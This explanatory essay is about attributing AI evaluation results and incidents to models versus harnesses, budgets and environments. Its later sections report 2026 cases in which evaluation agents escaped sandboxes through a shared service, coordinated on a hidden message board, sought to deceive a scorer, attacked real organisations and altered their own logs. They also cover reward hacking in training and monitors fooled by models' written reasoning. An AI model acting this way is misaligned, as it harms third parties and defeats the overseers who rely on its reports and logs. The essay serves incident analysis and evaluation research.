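Investigators can rarely rerun a real deletion, but anyone with access to a model can give it the same task hundreds of times. Repeated trials show how often a system succeeds or fails under stated conditions, and how that rate changes when a tester changes one factor and keeps the others the same. The difference between the two rates is the effect of that factor under those conditions, and it may be larger or smaller under others.

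### Two models and two harnesses

Suppose a developer tests an old model and a new one on the same tasks, each with a basic harness and a full one. This is a factorial comparison, in which every version of one factor appears with every version of the other. The success rates are:

| | Basic harness | Full harness | Gain from the full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
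| New model | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Gain from the new model | 20 points | 60 points | |

Within each column only the model differs, so the new model adds 20 points with the basic harness and 60 with the full one. Both figures are correct. The interaction is the difference between them:

(80 − 20) − (30 − 10) = 40 points

The same is true of the harness, which adds 10 points to the old model and 50 to the new one. Perhaps the new model is good at correcting its own code, but only the full harness lets it run the code and see the errors.

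A developer who tested only the old model with the basic harness and the new model with the full harness would see a 70-point rise but could not tell how much came from each change. Testing all four combinations shows that the new model alone adds 20 points, the full harness alone adds 10, and the remaining 40 appear only when both are present. Further trials cannot show whether those 40 points should be attributed to the model or the harness.

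Averaging gives a conventional answer. The new model adds 20 or 60 points, an average of 40, and the harness adds 10 or 50, an average of 30. The two averages add up to 70 because they split the interaction equally, as Shapley shares do. But no customer in the table gains 40 points by changing models. Customers with the basic harness gain 20, and those with the full one gain 60.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If the new model succeeded in 60% of trials with the full harness instead of 80%, the interaction would be 20 percentage points. But the new model would triple the success rate with either harness, so there would be no interaction on a ratio scale. Anyone who claims that the model and the harness contribute independently has to specify whether their effects add or multiply.

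Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. With 100 independent trials for each of the four combinations, the standard error is about 4 points for the model's average effect and 8 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 4 points would take four times as many trials. With only 20 trials per combination, a measured interaction of 40 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 75.

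### Direct and indirect effects

In these trials the tester chooses the harness, but in a working company the choice of model may change it. Suppose a company runs the old model with the basic harness and would install the full one if it adopted the new model. The harness is then a mediator, a factor through which the choice of model affects the result. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) defines several effects for such cases.

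Let x* be the old model and x the new one. Y(x, z) is the outcome with model x and harness z, Z(x) is the harness the company would use with model x, and E is an average over all cases. Then

Total effect = E[Y(x, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]

Controlled direct effect at z = E[Y(x, z)] − E[Y(x*, z)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]

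Each effect answers a different question about the company:

| Effect | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | What happens if the company adopts the new model and changes the harness as it normally would? | 80 − 10 = 70 points |
| Controlled direct | What does the new model add if the company has to use a particular harness? | 20 points (basic) or 60 (full) |
| Natural direct | What would the new model add if the company kept its present harness? | 30 − 10 = 20 points |
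| Natural indirect | What would the old model gain from the harness the company would install for the new one? | 20 − 10 = 10 points |

The natural direct and indirect effects come to 30 points, not 70. The missing 40 are the interaction again.

In this company the natural direct effect equals one of the controlled effects, but it may not in a mixed group of users. Suppose 25 of 100 companies already use the full harness with the old model, and the success rates in the first table hold for all of them. The natural direct effect is then 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30 points, which matches neither controlled effect. A regulator planning to require a particular harness would want the controlled effect, while a vendor that wants to know how much the new model will help customers who don't change their software would want the natural direct effect.

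A natural direct effect can be zero even when the factor is indispensable. In Pearl's example, a drug works only with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because it is calculated with the patient's untreated aspirin intake, which is none, although the drug has a positive controlled effect when the patient takes aspirin. Likewise, a model that works only with the full harness has no natural direct effect at a company that would install that harness only for this model.

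A tester can estimate controlled effects by assigning both the model and the harness at random. Natural effects are harder to estimate because they combine one treatment with the mediator's value under the other. For example, no one can leave a patient untreated and also observe how much aspirin that patient would have taken with the drug. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes an approach that avoids such quantities by defining only the controlled direct effect, but this approach has no indirect effect. The difficulty is smaller for software, which is easier to reset between trials than a company's staff. A tester can run the new model, record how many tokens (the units of text that models process) it uses, and then give the old model the same allowance on the same task.

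### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

A large difference between harnesses appeared in September 2026 in tests of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a system has to work out without instructions, with a score that depends on how efficiently it uses its moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses on the benchmark's semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

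| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's summary gives the best score for each harness, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, but at different effort levels. At maximum effort, the adapter adds 35.9 points. The effect of effort also depends on the harness. Going from none to maximum adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness and 1.9 with the adapter. With the adapter, the system already scores 96.7% when effort is set to none, which leaves almost no room to improve, so the small gain does not show that effort matters little.

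The adapter outperformed the Standard harness at a lower cost, $17,332 against $26,098 at maximum effort. An earlier experiment by OpenAI suggests why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens.

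OpenAI had an interest in this result because it sells the programming interface that offers both settings, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI's headline comparison changed both settings at once, so the two scores cannot separate the benefit of keeping the reasoning from the benefit of the summaries. In either case, the harness helps by giving the model back its own earlier work.

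Press coverage made the comparison more confusing. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own reports. Astra had used the adapter and Sol the Standard harness, so both the model and the harness had changed. In the form of the two-by-two table, the published scores are:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
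|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No comparable score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the model first accounts for 54.9 of the 92.1 points, and changing the harness and effort level afterwards accounts for the other 37.2. Calculating the split in the reverse order requires Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't substitute for that score because it comes from the public games, where Sol also started from a higher score. Still, the 38.3% makes TNW's headline hard to accept, because it shows that Sol stayed far below 100% with similar settings, so the harness doesn't produce such a score with just any model.

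ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different providers under the same minimal interface, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. The adapter results are more useful for estimating what customers can do with Astra, but a test of whether Astra is a better model than Sol should use a harness that both have run on.

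### How much the model is allowed to think

Testers also set how much inference compute a model can use, usually by limiting tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, varied inference compute in a controlled comparison. They tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with the same harness. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. The limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, far above the usual defaults.

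The gain from the larger budget depended heavily on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points, though this figure is rough because the sample contained only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The gain was only 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark whose usual budget is already about 16 million tokens, and HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose usual budget is small.

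The effect of budget also depended on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A test with a small budget can therefore understate what a new model adds, as the basic harness did in the invented table. McFadyen and colleagues also separated the ways newer models improved. On all six benchmarks in this analysis, including a set of computer security challenges, newer models solved a larger proportion of the tasks. They also solved tasks more consistently on five benchmarks and with fewer tokens on four.

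On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit repeated answers added 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and 9.3 points when it did not. Whether such feedback is available outside the test depends on the task. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, whereas a patient asking for a diagnosis may not learn for months whether it was correct. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit for any correct submission in an attempt, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks.

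*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) presents cases where changing the token budget reverses the ranking of models. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents' solutions kept improving, but the gains shrank, and eventually starting fresh sessions helped more than extending the current one. So the way a harness spends its tokens matters, as well as how many it spends. According to *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026), earlier studies often compared agents that differed in progress so far, budget and the resource they received, all at once. The paper's own experiment fixes the budget for the agent's final revision and varies what comes before it.

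For a dangerous capability, results at both large and small budgets are useful. McFadyen and colleagues note that large budgets indicate what a well-resourced group could do, while small ones indicate what people with little money could do. A score at one budget covers at most one of these cases.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Benchmarks measure what an AI system produces, but uplift, the improvement in what people achieve with the system, also depends on the people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants made a harmless virus-based carrier of the kind used in gene therapy. The trial randomly assigned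 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models greatly lowering the success rate or greatly raising it.

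Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The rate they observed in the internet group was much lower, and they calculated that at that rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

Other outcomes are weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without them (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models had the higher completion rate on 21. A statistical analysis done after the trial, which pooled the tasks, estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

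The trial isolates the effect of access to language models because both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, an inventory of materials, the same working hours and the same four-hour introduction to language models. Neither group could ask other people for technical help. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so their estimate doesn't account for a safeguard that public users may face.

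These constant conditions limit how far the trial's results apply to someone working alone. Participants did not have to find premises or buy materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. For someone without a laboratory, the effect could be zero if language models are useless without one, or larger than the trial's estimate if they are good at helping people set one up. In the terms used above, the trial estimates a controlled effect with a laboratory provided, and nobody ran the comparison without one.

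Access is also different from use. Access was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use the models. Some hardly used them, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens. Heavier users did no better in cell culture, but this is weak evidence about whether use helps, because participants who were struggling may have asked more questions.

The models are now old. At the start, in June 2025, they included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 was available only in the last week. The trial ended more than a year before GPT-6 Astra was released. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for frontier models or the effect of models with better tools, such as automated lab equipment. Participants had trouble with DNA assembly partly because the models often gave incorrect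 sequences and reagents, a fault that later models may not share.

### Research acceleration at an AI company

AI developers face a similar measurement problem in their own research. If a company's progress speeds up after it gives its staff a new model, the cause may be the model, but it may also be more computers, more researchers or a good idea that someone had without the model. Measuring the model's contribution requires comparing the company's progress with the progress it would have made over the same period without the model.

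Anthropic uses this idea in its 2026 system card assessing the capabilities and risks of Claude Opus 5. The company concludes that Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and is not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Faster progress from a larger computing budget would not count toward the threshold, because it would not be attributable to AI.

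A company could test substitution by giving the same work to the model and to an engineer, but to test acceleration it would have to compare the pace of the whole organisation with and without the model. A model that could not replace a single engineer might still help every engineer work faster. It is also possible for a model to write most of the company's code but barely change the company's pace, if experiments have to wait for available computers.

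A company could measure how much time the model saves on a task by randomly deciding which tasks its engineers may use it for. This would not directly measure the effect on the company's pace, because engineers who save time may start projects they would otherwise have skipped, or wait longer in the queue for computing time. Compute and AI assistance can also interact. If AI assistants propose more experiments than before, an extra computer becomes more valuable, and part of the acceleration cannot be attributed to either factor alone.

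### Existing tools as a baseline

Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet. This is one way to measure marginal risk, the difference in risk between a situation with an AI model and a baseline without it. The concept already existed in nuclear energy and transport. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied it to models whose weights anyone can download. They argued that the relevant question is how much such a model adds, and that showing it gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens is not enough, because the same information may be on the internet.

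Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left the analysis incomplete.

They also assessed the added risk from open models in two examples. They judged it to be low at the time for software that finds security flaws automatically, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of specific people.

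The framework allows several baselines, including a closed model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers. The choice of baseline matters because existing technology may already include AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. With the second baseline, each new model can look safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable.

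An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% without AI, each of five successive models raises it by half a percentage point, and developers have agreed not to release a model that adds more than one point:

| | Chance of attack | Increase over the previous model | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | | |
| First model | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
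| Second model | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Third model | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Fourth model | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Fifth model | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |

If developers compare each model with the previous one, all five models pass even though the risk more than triples, whereas the third fails if they compare it with a world without AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes this objection to industry safety frameworks that use earlier AI systems as the baseline, and warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks.

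Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had safety frameworks that referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided the reduction did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another.

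Withdrawing only one of two equivalent models changes nothing, as with the duplicate credentials in the database case, so each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk. Williams and colleagues add that the models may not be fully interchangeable. An attacker may be able to do more with two slightly different models than with either alone, and harms such as bad health advice probably grow with the number of users. A company may also misjudge a competitor's capabilities or safeguards because it has limited information about both.

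Some critics reject marginal risk as a standard altogether. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should naively be a third to a tenth of the total, which would still be very large if the total were catastrophic. But this assumes that the developers' risks add up. If their models are close substitutes, the marginal risk from each can be near zero even when the total is high, which is a better reason not to rely on the marginal figure alone.

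Williams and colleagues point out that total risk is difficult to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, whereas comparing two situations can be informative even when neither probability is known. A comparison with existing tools also suits some decisions better. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't withdraw its competitors' models, so it needs to know what its own release would add. But a government that can set rules for every developer at once has less reason to take the other models as given. Some statutes set their own baseline by excluding information that is already public.

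The same choice affects how future trials should be designed. Hong and colleagues blocked even the AI summaries in search engines for their internet group, so they measured uplift from a baseline without AI. If a developer now tested a new model against ordinary internet access, including AI answers, the measured uplift could shrink because the control group had better help. A trial could measure both the new model's addition and the accumulated effect of AI by using three groups: one without AI, one with the models already available, and one with the new model.

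## What investigations of real incidents attributed to the model and to its environment

Someone who investigates a real incident starts from a single course of events, jointly shaped by the model, the harness, the permissions and the decisions of staff, whereas a tester can change one factor and keep the rest the same. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test and acted against real organisations. Investigators then had to work out how much of what happened was due to the models, the test environments and the people in charge.

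Investigations often attributed incidents to "misconfiguration". A misconfiguration such as an open network connection can explain why the agent was able to act as it did. It helps explain why the agent did that rather than something else only if the mistake also affected what the model produced, for example by making a statement in its prompt false.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. According to its August technical report, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service called Artifactory. Some got past the network controls through a previously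 unknown flaw in that service. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had closed the agents' direct route to the internet and the agents opened an indirect one, so a wrong setting is not the main reason this was possible. But OpenAI had also let all these agents share one instance of Artifactory, where agents that were supposed to be isolated could leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI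 never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI attributed the agents' actions to impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages between agents. Its evidence on the tasks is fairly strong. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The same models were given both kinds of task, so their general tendencies cannot explain the difference. Running time might explain part of it, because hard tasks keep agents working longer, and agents used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

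An agent with an impossible task could still have stopped and reported that it was stuck. OpenAI traced the failure to do so to training. When it reviewed models' written reasoning from earlier training runs, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. Some of this behaviour had been rewarded. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a positive score. OpenAI also found that agents were most likely to probe their surroundings when the expected tools or internet access did not work. In this explanation, faulty tasks during training helped shape the model's weights, so that by July the model itself had a propensity for this behaviour, and faulty tasks in the later test helped set it off.

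The harness and prompt mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. With the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it was with the sparse prompts used for research models. If that result holds up, the test conditions help explain why the agents acted as they did, as well as why they were able to. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. They changed the harness and the prompt together, so they do not show which one made the difference. They also do not rule out the model as a cause. According to METR, the instructions in July made it plain that agents should use only one specified vulnerability in their assigned target.

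People had several chances to prevent the attack. In May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to Artifactory. They took the service offline and blocked the route they had identified. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, while the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the message board's significance.

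Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and is reviewing its procedures separately. The decision to resume the evaluations is as much a cause of the attack under the but-for test as the flaw in Artifactory, but OpenAI does not include it among the three factors in what it calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It is hard to accept that the events were unexpected, given what staff had seen in May and June.

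### What the agents were trying to do

According to OpenAI, the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the "flags", the secret strings that prove a task is complete. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They looked for ways to deceive this scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

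METR understands that OpenAI never put such a check in place, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had. A false belief about the environment was therefore one of the causes of the attack. The task instructions supported this belief by stating that using any other method would count as a failure, although the scoring did not enforce this.

The two accounts overlap more than the summaries suggest. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail, but they matter for prevention because removing the answers from Hugging Face would not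 have removed the agents' reason for studying the scorer.

Another explanation, which Fortune (2026) suggested in July, drawing partly on Hugging Face's own investigation, was that the models may not have regarded their actions as cheating. The transcripts METR read make this unlikely for many of the agents. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR found one agent that refused to join and a few that limited what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

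### Anthropic's two explanations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment Anthropic was using.

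In these misconfigured tests, the open connection let the models reach real systems, and the false statement in the prompt gave them a reason to treat those systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It acknowledged that its prompt had set no limits on where to look, and that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or monitored the tests more closely.

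Anthropic later revised this judgment in a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic now attributed the behaviour partly to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that a system was real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

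Part of the evidence came from running the models again from selected points in the original transcripts, sometimes after changing the information in front of them:

| Model | What happened in the incident | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued | It attacked significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
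| Claude Mythos 5 | It considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and continued | Clearer evidence that the systems were real made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | It realised that the target was real and stopped | It continued the attack in most reruns |

The lack of a stated scope explains much of Opus 4.7's behaviour, because information about authorisation changed what the model did. The false prompt explains less of Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results without the earlier conversation, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The tool results therefore contained recognisable signs of a real system, but something in the course of the task led the model to discount them.

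The third result weakens an encouraging observation in Anthropic's July disclosure, that its most recent model was the one that stopped. Anthropic warned at the time that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and the reruns suggest that the stop was partly luck. A single run can show that a model is able to stop, but not that it usually does.

Anthropic also tested several models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The environment cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for every model. But 30% is still a high rate, and Anthropic still believes that none of the original incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet. The results are harder to interpret because the models acted only after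 stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test but not in the original incident.

Some commentators gave more weight to the supplier. Cases at Meta and Google also involved Irregular, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* repeats the site's earlier summary of the pattern, "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", and concludes that the four Anthropic incidents were a supply-chain problem "rather than four independent model failures". A shared supplier explains well how models from different developers came to reach real systems, but it does not explain what each model did once it got there, which the reruns show varied for Anthropic's models.

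Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but this is not strong evidence that its models behave well elsewhere. Anthropic looked first for signs of internet access, and a model with the same tendencies in a properly closed environment would have had no real system to attack.

### The same tests with different models

In tests from 25 to 28 July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

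AISI listed five possible contributing factors. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions three: AISI had disabled some of the developers' safeguards, provided internet access, and not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. These conditions help explain why such actions were possible and perhaps why they seemed acceptable. But they don't explain why one model was responsible for 17 of the 19, if all the models worked under the same conditions.

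According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, seven models took part, but the totals don't show how many runs each model had, which a fair comparison requires. Sol's two unsanctioned actions occurred in at most two runs, so Mythos 5 accounts for eight or nine of the ten runs with such actions. If the 122 runs were divided evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in roughly half of its runs. If Mythos 5 had 80 of the 122 runs, it did so in about one in ten. The 17 unsanctioned actions are also not independent observations, because a single run can produce several.

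The tasks may also have differed. AISI's summary attributes the incident to a single challenge, but its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes 122 attempts on two challenges. If Mythos 5 more often attempted the challenge that made such behaviour more likely, some of the difference would be due to the task. Much of the difference is probably still due to the model, because Mythos 5 also stood out in Anthropic's replica, a separate test by a different team.

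In September 2026, AISI reported results from a full simulation, where no real organisation was at risk. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Here too, the uncertainty depends on the number of runs. For example, 14 and 3 successes out of 48 runs each would give these percentages, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 8 to 37 points.

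Even with many more runs, these rates would combine a model's propensity to begin an attack with its ability to finish one. If Astra and Sol began attacks equally often, the more capable model would still have the higher rate. Showing that Astra has a stronger propensity to go out of bounds would require counting attempts as well as successes.

### An attack directed by people

In cases of misuse, people supply the harmful aim, whereas nobody wanted the agents in the cases described so far to attack real organisations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code for espionage against about thirty organisations. The group succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

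That estimate describes the AI's share of the work, not its share of the causation. The operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, and without them there would have been no campaign. The percentage also depends on what counts as a unit of work. Counting requests will always make the AI's share look large, because software can send thousands of them in the time a person takes to make one decision.

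The claim is also harder to interpret because the group, by Anthropic's account, relied mainly on openly available security testing software, which its harness connected to the model. Critics in the security industry replied that attackers had automated much of this kind of work for years, and that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated some results and invented others. Measuring what the model added would require comparing the campaign with what the same operators could have done using the same tools without the model. The model could have done a large share of the work and still added little, if the operators would otherwise have used scripts. It would have added much more if they could not have attacked so many targets at once without it.

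As part of the attack, the group had deliberately misled Claude by saying that it was doing legitimate security testing. This false description helped produce the output. A false description also helped produce the output in Anthropic's evaluations, where the people running the test had given it by mistake.

### What logs can and cannot show

All of these investigations depended on logs. A typical transcript of an agent's run contains its tool requests, the results and often the reasoning the model wrote before each request. Investigators can compare the transcript with records from the systems the agent acted on to establish which agent sent a command, which credential it used and whether the command took effect.

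A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence of why it acted. Models do not always write down everything that influences them, and what they write can mislead. In July, Anthropic accepted too readily that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the same incident because it also accepted this too readily.

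Agents can also interfere with the record. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents made the record of a command differ from what happened. The alterations were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile, since METR found the altered results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. To settle the matter, investigators would need a separate record that the agents could not reach.

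The volume of transcripts was another obstacle. METR had about 1,300 of them, many millions of tokens long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the incident. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it, though it noticed no examples.

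Even a complete and accurate log covers only what happened. To find out whether an agent would have stopped if its prompt had stated the scope, investigators have to rerun the model with a prompt that does. Anthropic could do this with its own models, but METR could not do it with OpenAI's research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The restriction was a sensible precaution, but it left METR without the best way to separate the model's contribution from its environment's.

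Transcripts of an incident cannot show how the model acquired its propensities. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full independent investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies address the causes. METR's work at OpenAI did not cover either question or the quality of the company's response, so OpenAI's training-based explanation rests on its own review. Anthropic examined its own training data and found no definitive root cause.

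### Finding the failed step automatically

People cannot read so many transcripts, so researchers have tested whether language models can locate failures for them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this purpose. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators identified the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error.

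Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. This is the but-for test with a correct action as the baseline, and choosing the earliest step gives a single answer where the test alone might give several. If one agent makes a mistake and a second agent assigned to check the work misses it, correcting either might save the task. In the benchmark, the first agent's mistake is the decisive error, even if the second agent would be easier for an engineer to improve.

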